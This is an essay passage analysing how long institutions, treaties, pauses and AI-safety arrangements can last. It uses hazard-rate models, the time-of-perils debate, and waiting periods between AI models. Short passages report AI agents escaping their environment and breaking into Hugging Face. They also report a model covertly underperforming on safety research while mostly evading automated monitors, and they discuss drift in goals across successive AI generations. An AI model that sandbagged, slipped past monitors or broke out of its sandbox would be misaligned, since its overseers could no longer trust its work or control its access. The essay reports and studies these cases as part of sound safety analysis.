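Even if extreme stability is feasible, Finnveden and colleagues accept that almost nobody might want an institution whose goals they could not later change. They also think that anyone who did want one would find reaching agreement with other powers a larger obstacle than the cost. AI could also help with reaching agreement, because rivals could design a system together to enforce a compromise without having to trust each other to keep it.

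Many kinds of people could have reasons to try to lock in values. Some dictators have wanted lasting influence, and libertarians might want permanent protection for individual freedom. People who are unsure what is best might still want to ensure that nobody ever uses a weapon capable of destroying civilisation. Finnveden and colleagues add that AGI could speed up wars and political change so much that rulers would need far more stable institutions just to stay safe for the rest of their lives. Once rulers had built such institutions, making them last much longer might take little extra effort.

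Another argument is that some kind of lock-in will happen eventually, because even a small yearly chance of entering a permanent state, such as a world dictatorship that nobody could overthrow, becomes a near certainty over a long enough period. Karnofsky similarly argues that a society that avoids lock-in can always choose it later, but may never be able to reverse that choice. The first argument assumes that the yearly chance stays the same, but people who wanted to keep the future open would try to reduce it.

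MacAskill thinks much could be settled soon. In the Forethought essay, he expects the variance in the future's value, a measure of how widely the possible outcomes differ, to fall by about a third this century, mostly from causes other than human extinction or a takeover by AI. A government could lock in its values in stages, using ten years of safety to make itself safe for another twenty, without having to secure a million years at the start.

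## Risk that falls with time

For a government to use ten safe years to secure another twenty, its yearly risk of losing power must keep falling. How long it lasts depends on how fast that risk falls and whether it stops falling.

### How fast the hazard has to fall

Something has a nonzero chance of lasting forever only if its total hazard over all time, H, is finite. That chance is then e^(−H). If the hazard always stays above some fixed positive level, the total is infinite and the thing is certain to end eventually.

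Suppose the regime with a 1% yearly hazard becomes safer, with the hazard halving every 100 years. Its total hazard over all time is about 1.44, which gives it a 24% chance of lasting forever. Now add a danger of 1 in 100,000 a year that no reform can remove. The chance of lasting 1,000 years falls by only about a quarter of a percentage point, but the chance of lasting a million years falls from 24% to 0.001%. A thousand years of records would not be enough to tell whether that danger existed.

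If the yearly risk of death levels off rather than falls, there is no maximum age, but surviving for a very long time is still unlikely. *Is there a cap on longevity?* (2021) estimates that people who reach 110 have about an even chance of surviving each further year, whatever their age. At that rate, a 110-year-old has about a one-in-a-million chance of reaching 130. Similarly, a state whose risk stops rising after two centuries still has almost no chance of lasting a million years.

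A hazard can also fall towards zero too slowly to leave any chance of surviving forever. If it is proportional to 1/t^κ, where t is age, the total hazard over all time is finite only if κ is greater than 1, as Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) point out in *Existential Risk and Growth*. Suppose a one-year-old institution has a yearly hazard of 1% that falls in inverse proportion to its age, to 0.1% at age ten and 0.01% at age 100. It has an 87% chance of reaching a million years and a 76% chance of reaching a trillion. But every tenfold increase in age adds the same amount to the total hazard, so its chance of survival still tends to zero. If the hazard fell with the square of age instead, the institution would have a 99% chance of lasting forever.

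### Lock-in escape velocity

MacAskill calls gaining safety in stages "lock-in escape velocity." In the Forethought essay, the leaders of a world government make it very likely that they will keep power for 10 years, then for 20 more, then for another 40. If the stages keep doubling in length, they reach a million years in power in the 17th stage and a trillion in the 37th.

The table gives their chance of still being in power if the risk of losing it in the first stage is 5%. The columns differ in what happens to that risk in later stages.

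| Time horizon | Risk stays at 5% per stage | Risk is 5% divided by the stage's number | Risk halves at each stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 years | 84% | 91% | 91% |
| 1,000 years | 71% | 88% | 90% |
| 1 million years | 43% | 84% | 90% |
| 1 billion years | 26% | 82% | 90% |
| 1 trillion years | 15% | 81% | 90% |
| Forever | 0% | 0% | 90% |

The regime can last forever only if the risks of all the stages add up to a finite total, as they do when the risk halves with each stage. At a steady 5% risk per stage, the chance of survival falls to 1% after about 90 stages, or 10²⁸ years. If the risk is 5% divided by the stage's number, the chance of survival also tends to zero, but takes more than half a million stages to fall to 50%. Over any period that people argue about, such a regime would be nearly as likely to survive as one that might be permanent.

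Even a steady 95% chance of success in each stage is demanding, because the stages get longer. The yearly hazard has to fall from about 0.5% in the first stage to about 1 in 13 million in the seventeenth.

Loyal AI, ageless rulers and the defeat of foreign rivals could each greatly lower the hazard. MacAskill adds that advanced AI would help leaders foresee the results of their decisions, so they would be less likely to lose power by mistake. Leaders who expected to live indefinitely would also have a selfish reason to keep the regime going. But some of these gains, such as defeating the last rival, can happen only once. For the risk to keep shrinking from stage to stage, the regime would need protections it could go on adding to, such as more copies of its founding AI or settlements around more stars.

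Natural disasters could stop the process. If their risk is 1 in 10,000 per century, as Ord estimates, a regime no better protected than humanity is now would have a 16% chance of lasting a million years, compared with 43% without that risk, and practically no chance of lasting ten million.

The people in charge might also stop wanting the same thing. MacAskill (2025), in *Bootstrapping to viatopia*, describes a benign version of the process: the country leading in AI pauses development for a month to think, then decides whether it needs longer. Jacob Watts, commenting on the post, objects that a government entrenching itself has the same motive throughout, whereas people still deliberating may change their minds about whether to continue. But a government's motive can change too, especially if each stage has different rulers.

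MacAskill thinks the American founders may already have started such a process. Some of their liberal values are still recognisable after about 250 years, and AI might one day enforce institutions based on them. On a schedule of doubling stages, 250 years is only the fifth.

### The time of perils

Some people hope for a similar fall in the risk to humanity as a whole. The time of perils hypothesis is the claim that existential risk is high now but will become low if humanity survives the next few centuries. The astronomer Carl Sagan popularised the idea, arguing that a civilisation gains the power to destroy itself before it has the wisdom to hold back. Hagens (2026) reports in *A Country of Geniuses* that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in early 2026 that humanity was entering this "technological adolescence" because of AI.

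In *The Precipice*, Ord puts the risk of existential catastrophe this century at one in six, with misaligned AI the largest source. Nearly all of the risk comes from what people do rather than from natural disasters. Ord compares humanity to a child that will acquire prudence, patience and other virtues as it grows up. According to a review on Slate Star Codex, he imagines historians of the far future looking back on the 1900s and 2000s as one long Cuban Missile Crisis.

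If the risk stayed at one in six per century, humanity would have a 16% chance of lasting 1,000 years and about a 1 in 80 million chance of lasting 10,000. Anyone who accepts Ord's figure and still expects a very long future therefore has to believe that the risk will fall.

Thorstad, in *High risk, low reward* (2023), calculates how much the value of reducing risk depends on whether risk falls over time. Suppose each century of human life has the same value and the risk is always 20% a century. The expected future is then worth only four centuries, and cutting this century's risk from 20% to 18% is worth a tenth of a century. If the risk were always 2%, cutting this century's to 1.8% would be worth the same, because there would be less risk to remove but more future to save.

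If the risk later falls, cutting it now can be worth much more. The last three columns below show the value, in centuries of human life, of cutting this century's risk from 20% to 18%.

| Length of the perilous period | Chance of surviving it | Later risk 1% a century | Later risk 0.1% a century | Later risk 0.01% a century |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 centuries | 64% | 1.6 | 16 | 160 |
| 5 centuries | 33% | 0.9 | 8.3 | 82 |
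| 10 centuries | 11% | 0.4 | 2.8 | 27 |
| 20 centuries | 1% | 0.1 | 0.4 | 3 |
| 50 centuries | 0.001% | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

So the perilous period has to be short and the later risk very low. How low that risk must be depends on the time horizon. At a risk of 0.1% per century, humanity would be safe by most people's standards for the next hundred years, but would have a 0.005% chance of lasting a million years.

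Thorstad doubts that the risk will fall this far this soon. People usually think the risk is high because new technology is so destructive, and future technology will probably be more powerful still. In an earlier version of the paper, *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* (2022), he called the hypothesis "probably false". In the later version, he concludes only that the arguments he examines for it are inconclusive.

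Thorstad thinks the appeal to growing wisdom lacks detail. Wisdom might mean that countries unite and act for humanity as a whole. But China and India each have more than 15% of the world's population, so a world government would have less than seven times as many people to protect as either of them. Thorstad allows that unity might make reducing the risk up to twenty times as important to those in charge, but the risk would have to fall two-thousandfold to go from 20% to 0.01% a century.

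He also doesn't think settling space would help soon enough. An asteroid is very unlikely to hit two planets in quick succession, but natural disasters are only a small part of the danger. An AI that had taken over the Earth could probably deal with a colony on Mars, and people who could release a deadly engineered virus on Earth could probably get it to Mars too. The distances between stars might give later settlements years of warning, but only after many millennia.

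Thorstad takes an argument from economics more seriously. Pollution tends to rise as a country industrialises and then fall once people are rich enough to pay for cleaner air, a pattern known as the environmental Kuznets curve. Leopold Aschenbrenner argued in 2020 that existential risk could follow the same path. Thorstad replied that the model treated consumption as the source of the danger, when the main worries are about technology. Safety research can also be dangerous, since a system that can deflect asteroids could be used to send one towards the Earth. Countries also underinvest in safety because most of the benefit goes to others.

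Trammell and Aschenbrenner have since built a model in which technology itself raises the hazard and a planner can give up some consumption to lower it. While people are poor, extra consumption is worth more than safety, so the hazard rises. Later they have plenty to consume and more to lose, so the planner spends more on safety. What happens in the long run depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value:

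- If doubling people's consumption more than halves the value of an extra dollar, the hazard eventually falls exponentially and humanity may survive indefinitely.
- If it exactly halves that value, the hazard falls only in proportion to 1/t, and catastrophe is certain in the end.
- If it reduces that value by less than half, the hazard settles at a fixed level, which also makes catastrophe certain.

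Trammell and Aschenbrenner think the evidence favours the first case. In their example, the hazard is 0.1% a year today and peaks in about 25 years, and humanity has a 65% chance of never suffering a catastrophe of its own making.

This model resolves the complaint about consumption, but it still has one planner making the best choice for everyone, so it doesn't show that rival governments would spend enough. Trammell and Aschenbrenner also show how growth could increase risk if safety did not keep pace. Suppose the hazard is the level of technology multiplied by a safety factor that falls as one over the square of time. If technology grows in proportion to the square root of time, the total hazard is finite. If technology instead grows faster than in proportion to time, the total is infinite and catastrophe becomes certain.

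Stopping all progress would not make people safe forever either, because dangerous technologies already exist and a constant hazard eventually leads to catastrophe. In a revised version of the paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) conclude that the growth rate that minimizes total risk is usually above zero and may be high.

In other models, the risk rises. In *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), faster growth in a world run by AI raises the hazard unless someone reduces the risks. In one version, steady growth adds the same amount to the hazard every year. If it added 0.001 percentage points a year, starting from zero, humanity would have a 95% chance of surviving a century but less than a 1% chance of surviving a millennium. *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations* (2017) considers what happens as more people gain the means to end civilisation. If civilisation had an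 even chance of lasting 600 years with the number of such people constant, it would have an even chance of lasting only about 190 years with that number growing by 1% a year.

### Whether AI would end the perils

Thorstad leaves out the argument that many people who worry about AI find most convincing, which is that AI itself could end the time of perils. They expect aligned AI to prevent misaligned AI and deal with the other threats. Much of the danger from AI may also come from developing it for the first time, a risk people would face only once. A one-off risk of 10% reduces humanity's chance of survival by a tenth at every later horizon, whereas a 10% risk in every century leaves a 35% chance of surviving a millennium.

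Bernard (2023), in *Charting the precipice*, lists 18 premises that this argument may need. If each had a 75% chance of being true and they were independent, the chance that all were true would be 0.56%. Bernard warns against taking that number seriously, since the premises are related and some may be unnecessary. Several concern whether a long future would be good. Five are directly about whether the risk would fall: aligned AI can solve the other threats, it stops misaligned AI, it stays aligned indefinitely, bad actors never control it, and no unknown danger appears. On the same assumptions, the chance that all five are true would be 24%.

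Some of the five are easier to satisfy over shorter periods. AI that stayed aligned for 1,000 years would be enough for a 1,000-year horizon. Others may be hard to satisfy from the start. Bernard suggests, for instance, that if biological weapons remain easier to make than to defend against, AI might have to monitor people more closely than they would accept.

Supporters don't need to be certain that the risk will fall. Bernard quotes one who thinks the rate of catastrophe will quite likely approach zero within a few centuries if civilisation survives. A 50% chance of a future lasting a billion years gives an expected 500 million years. A falling risk would also make early differences fade more slowly than in Tarsney's model, where the rate is constant.

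### Why risk can seem to fall when nothing gets safer

Suppose half of a group of new regimes have a yearly hazard of 2%, half have a hazard of 0.2%, and these hazards never change. The average hazard is 1.1% at first. After a century most of the fragile regimes have fallen, and the average among the survivors is 0.46%. After two centuries it is 0.25%. A historian who knew only when each regime began and ended might wrongly conclude that individual regimes get safer with age.

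Something like this seems to happen on Wikipedia. *Not All Memories Age the Same* (2026) sorts the encyclopedia's content into six groups and finds that in all of them, the longer a piece of content has survived, the less likely it is to change. The effect is strongest for the most volatile group. The paper attributes this to selection, since editors have repeatedly approved the volatile content that survives many edits. Under all of the fitted curves, any piece of content would eventually change. Even in the most volatile group, the total hazard grows very slowly, roughly with the sixth root of time, but without limit.

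People often expect old things to last longer than new ones, a pattern called the Lindy effect. Taleb attributes it to some things growing more robust under stress. Ord (2023) shows in *The Lindy Effect* that it can appear even when nothing grows more robust, as long as nobody knows how large the hazard is.

Suppose something has a constant hazard, and any value between zero and K seems equally likely. Averaging over all those values gives its chance of surviving to age t:

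S(t) = (1 − e^(−Kt)) / (Kt) ≈ 1/(Kt)

Once Kt is large, the approximation holds and the chance halves each time the age doubles. The thing then has an even chance of lasting as long again, like the 2,000-year-old institution discussed earlier. The hazard itself never changes, and each year of survival is just further evidence that it was low all along. Ord compares this to watching a radioactive atom of unknown type. The longer it goes without decaying, the longer we should expect it to last, though the atom is no more stable than before.

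Even something growing more fragile can show the effect. If a regime's hazard rises in proportion to its age, but nobody knows how steeply, a regime that has lasted 100 years has an even chance of lasting about 41 more, and one that has lasted 200 has an even chance of lasting about 83 more. The effect disappears if the hazard rises exponentially, as it does for people in later life.

The physicist Richard Gott reached a similar rule by assuming that we see a thing at a random moment in its life. There is then a 95% chance that its remaining life is between 1/39 of its age and 39 times its age. In 1993 he applied this rule to 44 Broadway plays, and all 42 that had closed by 2016 fell within the range. But the range is very wide, running from less than two years to more than 2,700 for a 70-year-old regime. Ord adds that age overestimates remaining life as often as it underestimates it, even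 for people, but is usually far off for an individual person. Age works best as an estimate for someone who knows little else about the thing.

If the hazard can't fall below some minimum, the Lindy effect eventually fades. Even without a minimum, the estimated hazard falls only in proportion to 1/t, which is too slow to give any chance of lasting forever. Expecting permanence requires a reason other than age to think the hazard is falling faster than that.

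Suppose an AI-run government has lasted ten years. By the Lindy rule, it has a 1% chance of lasting another 1,000 years and a 0.001% chance of lasting another million. Someone who thinks it is on MacAskill's path, with a 95% chance of success at each stage, would put its chance of reaching a million years at 45%. Ten years of survival is weak evidence about which estimate is right, because a regime with a constant 1% annual hazard would also have had a 90% chance of lasting that long.

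## Alignment arguments that need stability for months or decades

Most proposals for reducing the risk from AI need something to last for months or decades, until something else can take over, rather than for a million years.

| Strategy | What has to last | For how long | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting periods between models | Companies' willingness to wait, and their lead over rivals who don't | Weeks or months for each model, over several years | A stronger model helps to build the next one |
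| A pause or treaty | The ban and the means of checking it | Until people know how to align more capable AI | Development resumes |
| Deterrence | Each state's ability to detect and sabotage a rival's project | As long as states have reason to race | A treaty or a race |
| AI that aligns its successors | The goals people gave the first system | From a few generations of AI to hundreds | AI that people may be unable to check |
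| Laws and company rules | The rule and its enforcement | Until a better rule replaces it | New rules or none |

### Waiting periods

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing automated AI development. They wrote that society may need "the option to buy time", but did not say how much.

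In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) thinks that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong, if companies spent that time on alignment. He thinks the same delay would have achieved little in 2023, because models were then too weak for researchers to learn much about the dangers from them.

In November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) outlined a law that would include a speed limit. A company that trained a much stronger model would have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before using it to improve future models, and a government agency could lengthen the wait. Amodei still opposes a general pause. Anthropic itself will wait 14 days, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026).

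Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, tested these waits in a model built by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. A 60-day wait delayed superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, by 126 days, and a 14-day wait delayed it by 37 days. The delays add up over successive AI models, but each is shorter than the wait itself because research continues with the previous model, which is only slightly weaker. Suppose a new model lets a company do research 20% faster than the last one. In a 60-day wait, the company does work that would have taken 50 days with the new model, so it loses only 10 days.

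Gaining Amodei's extra year would therefore require companies to wait longer after each model. If the delay grew in proportion to the wait, they would have to wait about 174 days. Gould and Bostock's two results suggest that the delay grows more slowly, so the wait would have to be even longer.

Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, reports similar estimates from the AI Futures Project, with wide uncertainty, but disagrees about how much time people need. Lifland doubts that anyone is within a year or two of knowing how to align superintelligent AI and thinks it will take many years of slowdown to make the risk very small. The US lead over China is much shorter than that, so American companies probably couldn't wait long enough unless China slowed down too. The time needed depends on how much alignment research remains, so modelling the delay more precisely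 can't settle the disagreement.

Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, makes a more generous calculation and still finds the gain unimpressive. If AI escapes human control after six more generations, and no progress happens during the 14-day waits, the waits delay the loss of control by 84 days. Häggström wants companies to stop altogether, whether or not their rivals do.

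The effect of a pause also depends on what it covers. Lifland reports that postponing a model's first stage of training by six weeks, while other research continues, would delay dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though this estimate may be slightly too low. According to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026), OpenAI paused parts of its frontier development after its agents escaped their intended environment in August 2026 and broke into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra at the start of September, so the pause either was short or did not cover that release.

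### Pauses and treaties

Some people want a pause with no fixed end. More than 50,000 people have signed an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65*. The letter calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until the public supports it and scientists broadly agree that people can do it safely.

Such a ban succeeds if the research finishes before the ban collapses. Suppose the ban has a constant yearly hazard, h, and the research has a constant yearly chance, s, of finishing. The chance that the research finishes first is

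s / (s + h)

Nyarko's *Giving the Treaty a Purpose* provides some evidence about h from 7,966 agreements the United States made with other countries between 1982 and 2012. A fifth of them ended during that period. Those had lasted 7.3 years on average, but that figure understates how long agreements last because it leaves out the four fifths that survived. Nyarko observed the average agreement in force for about 15 years, so the overall hazard was about 1.3% a year.

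Treaties, which need a two-thirds majority in the Senate, lasted longer than executive agreements, which don't. For a typical agreement, Nyarko gives the chance of ending within the 30-year window as 15% for a treaty and 50% for an executive agreement. These look like cumulative hazards mislabelled as probabilities, because hazards of 0.15 and 0.5 correspond to probabilities of 14% and 39%, which almost exactly match another pair of figures in the paper. If so, the yearly hazards are about 0.5% and 1.7%.

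Treaties are most common in areas such as extradition, where countries have little to gain by leaving. A ban on the most powerful AI would be more like nuclear arms control. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) considers START, the 1991 treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union on long-range nuclear weapons, perhaps the closest precedent. START ran for its full 15 years, from 1994 to 2009, although the Soviet Union had collapsed before it took effect. Its successor, New START, took effect in 2011 (NTI, *The End of New START*). The United States and Russia extended it once, by five years. It expired on 5 February 2026, after the United States did not answer a Russian offer to keep observing its main limits (Liang 2026, *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty*).

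Treaties with no end date can also end. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), which itself proposes a treaty, cites the INF Treaty on medium-range missiles, which the United States left in 2019 after 31 years. The United States also left the ABM Treaty on missile defences in 2002, after 30 years.

A treaty can also stop working before it expires. *Nuclear Arms Control Was Eroding Long Before New START’s Expiration* (The Moscow Times, 2026) notes that Russia suspended its part in New START's verification in 2023. Both sides therefore took part for only 12 of the treaty's 15 years.

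Whether arms control as a whole has been stable depends on what counts as an interruption. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* describes 2026 as the first time since 1972 that no treaty has capped strategic nuclear weapons. Just Security's *The End of Treaty Nostalgia* calls this kind of claim historically inaccurate, because arms control was never continuous. The first limits on strategic missiles expired in 1977, the United States and the Soviet Union never ratified the treaty meant to replace them, and START took effect only in 1994. By that count, binding limits were in force for about 36 of the 53 years, though both countries kept roughly to the old limits for part of the gap.

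In *The Institutional Design of Arms Control*, Budlong (2021) studied 29 arms-control agreements that had taken effect to find features that help agreements last. Budlong counted an agreement as long-lived if it lasted more than 24 years, and as still in force if a later one replaced it, so START did not count as ending in 2009. Surprisingly, agreements without verification tended to last longer. Perhaps countries have little reason to leave an agreement that they can break unnoticed. Budlong stresses that longevity doesn't imply compliance. An AI ban without verification could last for decades while companies secretly trained the models it prohibited.

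*The Irreversibility Paradox* (2023) describes how negotiators want disarmament to last but often have to include a right to withdraw so that legislators at home will accept the treaty. Destroying weapons can make the effects outlast the treaty, because rebuilding them takes time. After a pause on AI, companies might have much less to rebuild. If they kept their chips and went on improving them, progress could jump when the pause ended, so a ten-year pause might delay dangerous AI by far less than ten years.

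The table applies the formula to three possible hazards. The last is that of an agreement with a mean life of 15 years.

| Yearly hazard of the ban | Chance that research finishes first if it takes 2 years on average | 10 years on average | 50 years on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% (typical treaty) | 99% | 95% | 80% |
| 1.7% (typical executive agreement) | 97% | 86% | 55% |
| 6.7% (mean life of 15 years) | 88% | 60% | 23% |

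If solving alignment takes only a couple of years, even a fairly fragile agreement will probably hold long enough. If it takes 50, people who expect a pause to work must also expect the pause to be much more durable than recent nuclear treaties.

*How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) suggests a less ambitious start, in which the US adopts domestic rules and then tries to extend them to other countries. It argues that domestic limits would also slow China, because Chinese companies would have weaker American models to learn from or steal. The domestic rules would have to last only until an international agreement took effect.

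### Deterrence between states

States might restrain one another without a treaty. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that if one state seemed close to building AI that would let it dominate the others, its rivals could sabotage the project. They might begin with cyberattacks and, if those failed, bomb the data centres. The threat of sabotage should deter states from trying to build such AI. Hendrycks and colleagues call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

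The record of nuclear deterrence is more reassuring about the next decade than about the next century. The highest yearly risk of nuclear war compatible with 80 years without one is about 3.7%, and even at that rate there would be a 69% chance of avoiding one for another ten years.

A country can retaliate after a nuclear attack, but it has to sabotage a rival's AI project before the project succeeds. Deterrence over AI therefore depends on finding the project in time, which may get harder. Suppose a dangerous project needs 100,000 chips today and the number falls tenfold every two years. After four years, 1,000 chips would be enough, and those are much easier to hide. Deterrence could then be reliable for two years and unreliable after ten, even if every government remained just as willing to act.

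### AI systems that align their successors

Another plan is to align very capable AI in steps. People align a system they can still check, that system helps align a slightly more capable one, and so on. The horizon here is measured in generations. If each handover has a 99% chance of preserving the intended goals, those goals have a 90% chance of surviving ten generations and a 37% chance of surviving 100. At six months per generation, 100 generations would take 50 years. If AI sped up its own development until a generation took a week, they would take less than two years.

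The 99% could instead mean that each system keeps 99% of its predecessor's values. The total error then depends on whether the individual errors point in the same direction. A hundred random errors of 1% partly cancel out and typically leave a total error of about 10%. If every error erodes the same values, only about 37% of them remain.

Correction could stop errors from building up indefinitely. Suppose each generation adds one point of error, and testers then remove a fifth of the accumulated error. The error left after each round of testing levels off at four points, however many generations follow. But the testers need a fixed standard to compare each model with. If every model checks its successor only against itself, nobody will notice the drift that has already happened.

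AI can already correct some errors. Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues reported in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (August 2026) that AI agents at Anthropic had reduced ten measurable failures, including deception and sycophancy, in small open models. The agents' best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers. This is good evidence that AI can reduce failures people know how to measure, but weaker evidence that a system can align a successor more capable than itself, since the models the agents worked on were small.

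Judging which research is worth doing seems harder. In *TASTE* (August 2026), Baig, Joren and Benton showed models 92 pairs of safety research proposals and asked them to choose one from each pair. The best model agreed with experts 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for humans and 50% for guessing. With so few pairs, 60% is about two standard errors above guessing. When Sarah Wang repeated the test with newer models in November, two scored near chance and one scored below it.

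A model may also do worse work than it could. OpenAI's *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026) compared matched coding tasks that differed in their stated purpose. GPT-6 Astra completed about 16% of the graded items when the purpose was to improve AI capabilities, but only 10% when it was safety research. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol had shown essentially no gap, so the problem appeared in a later generation. OpenAI's automated monitors mostly missed it, though staff had noticed the model abandoning solutions that worked.

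Waiting periods could help here even if they hardly delay superintelligence. Suppose each new generation has a 5% chance of a serious fault. If testers catch half of these faults before the model helps build the next one, there is a 60% chance of getting through 20 generations without a missed fault. If a 60-day wait let them catch nine tenths, the chance would rise to 90%. The value of the wait would then depend mostly on how good the tests were.

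### Laws and company rules

The EU's AI Act has no end date, but its duties for high-risk AI, such as systems that screen job applicants, have not yet applied. They were due to start in August 2026, or a year later for AI in products such as medical devices. An amendment that took effect on 27 July, six days before the first deadline, postponed them to December 2027 and August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). The same amendment added a ban on apps that create fake nude images, so the ease of amending the Act has delayed some parts of it and strengthened others.

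A law can also lose its effect while its text stays the same. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. If better methods cut the operations needed to reach a given level of ability by two thirds each year, then in just over two years developers could match a model that takes 10²⁶ operations today while staying below the threshold. The European Commission can change the threshold, but it would have to keep lowering it as methods improve.

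Companies can bind themselves too. Anthropic's October 2026 filing to sell shares to the public describes a trust that elects a majority of the board and whose trustees may not directly hold the company's stock. *Fortune* reported that month that the trust's power has no end date but can be amended. The trust has existed only since 2023, and by the rule of three, three years without a break exclude only hazards above about 100% a year. Its record therefore barely helps predict how long the arrangement will last.

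The same filing gives Anthropic's seven founders 50.1% of the vote on most other matters, through a company they hold together. Their control ends once the number of founders in that company has been below three for 90 days. If each founder independently had a 5% chance of leaving in any year, their control would have a 99% chance of lasting five years, a 90% chance of lasting ten, a 49% chance of lasting 20 and a 1% chance of lasting 50. Someone who expects the most dangerous period to come within five years could therefore treat the founders' control as almost fixed.

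Legal power may prove weaker than expected when someone uses it. OpenAI's non-profit also had control of the company with no end date. In November 2023, its board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. Nearly all the staff threatened to leave, Altman returned within five days, and most of the directors who had dismissed him left the board. Anthropic's structure is different, but its trust has not faced a comparable test.

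### Reducing risk without lock-in

The case for making AI safe doesn't have to depend on the distant future. About 8 billion people are alive today. If an AI catastrophe would kill them all, reducing its probability by one percentage point would save 80 million lives in expectation. The health programmes in Tarsney's comparison save a life for about $3,000, so saving 80 million people through them would cost $240 billion if the cost per life stayed the same. Someone who gave no weight to future generations could therefore justify spending up to that much on the reduction, provided the money would achieve it.

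This argument is also much less sensitive to later risks. Suppose people alive today have 40 years left on average. If they survive this year's danger but then face a 1% risk of catastrophe every year, they can still expect about 33 more years. The same annual risk would remove almost all of the expected value of a million-year future.

Delay is harder to justify over a short horizon. Amodei thinks AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. About 60 million people die each year. If AI would eventually prevent half of those deaths, delaying it by a year would lead to 30 million more deaths, or about 0.4% of everyone alive. Someone who cares only about present people would accept a year's pause only if it reduced the risk of extinction by at least 0.4 percentage points. Someone who expects a long and valuable future would accept the same delay for a much smaller reduction.

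Karnofsky considers how much of his case for calling this the most important century would survive if lock-in were impossible. He still assumes that AI will greatly speed up science and lead to a world run by digital people, misaligned AI or something else very unlike humans, but he supposes that billions of unpredictable years will follow. This century would still be humanity's last chance to shape the transition. He thinks most of the spirit of his argument survives, and he worries more about whether AI will change the world so quickly.

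But "last chance" is also a claim about stability, because it assumes that humans won't later regain their place as the main force in the world. If they could do so within a few centuries, the transition would matter enormously to the people who lived through it but perhaps much less to later generations.

Karnofsky also argues that this century could be important even if no lock-in happens. If lock-in, predictable competition and a changing, unpredictable world are equally likely, and events this century determine which one happens, then keeping the future open would be a major achievement. This argument still needs lock-in to be possible, because otherwise there would be less to prevent.

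### What a stopgap leads to

Judging a strategy only by the period it covers can miss the risks it creates for later. Suppose there is a 10% chance of an AI catastrophe in the next ten years, and an international authority with the power to inspect every data centre would cut this to 5%. Suppose there is also a 10% chance that, after those ten years, the authority uses its powers to become a permanent dictatorship. Over ten years the authority looks like a success, because it raises the chance of avoiding disaster from 90% to 95%. Over a century, if a dictatorship also counts as a disaster and no other dangers arise, the chance is about 86% with the authority and 90% without it.

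Supporters of the authority could reply that people will understand AI better in ten years and can decide then what to do. That is a good reason to accept a temporary measure, as long as people will still be able to end it. A fixed expiry date would help, but would also limit how long the protection lasts. If alignment research takes ten years on average and has the same chance of finishing every year, it has a 37% chance of being unfinished when a ten-year authority expires.

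## Alignment arguments that need stability for centuries or for good

A stopgap succeeds if it lasts until something better replaces it. Other arguments about AI concern conditions with no planned replacement. Some people hope that humanity can become permanently safe, and some fear that people will permanently lose control of the future. If the safety or the loss of control lasted only a century, neither the hope nor the fear would have come true.

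### Staying safe while people decide

In *The Precipice*, Ord calls the hopeful version of lasting stability existential security, a condition in which existential risk is low and stays low. Once humanity reached it, he would like people to begin a long reflection and work out what kind of future is best before they do anything irreversible. Existential security has no end date, so the risk has to keep falling fast enough for its total over all time to be finite. For the long reflection, the risk has to stay low only until people finish thinking.

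Nobody knows how long the reflection would take. MacAskill suggests that it could take months, or thousands of years if people want to do all the thinking themselves instead of deferring to AI advisers. To have a 90% chance of getting through a 100-year reflection, people could accept a risk of catastrophe of up to 10% a century. For a 10,000-year reflection, the risk could be no more than about 0.1% a century, which is roughly 160 times lower than Ord's estimate for this century.

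The risk also determines how much another century of reflection must improve the eventual future to be worthwhile. If the risk is 0.1% a century, the future must be more than 0.1% better. At Ord's estimate of one in six, it must be more than 20% better.

A reflection can also fail without a catastrophe. If a ruler or a religious movement imposes a permanent answer halfway through, the debate ends even if everyone survives. Suppose that in each century people have a 10% chance of finishing, a 1% chance of suffering a catastrophe and a 5% chance of having an answer forced on them. They then have about a 63% chance of finishing before either of the others happens. Removing the risk of catastrophe would raise that only to 67%.

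So the long reflection has to keep safety stable while leaving moral opinion open to change. It can do both because these are different variables. A court, for example, can keep the same rules of evidence for decades while its verdicts remain unpredictable. In the picture of the ball, the reflection needs a wide valley with a flat floor and high ridges, so that the ball can easily reach any part of the floor but hardly ever leaves the valley.

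Preventing dangerous actions without closing off people's choices is harder over long periods. A ban on redesigning human bodies might prevent some dangerous research and close off very little in 20 years. Over 2,000 years, it could rule out whole ways of life that people might have chosen after thinking about them. As Hanson objected, whoever enforces the ban could also use that power to settle the debate.

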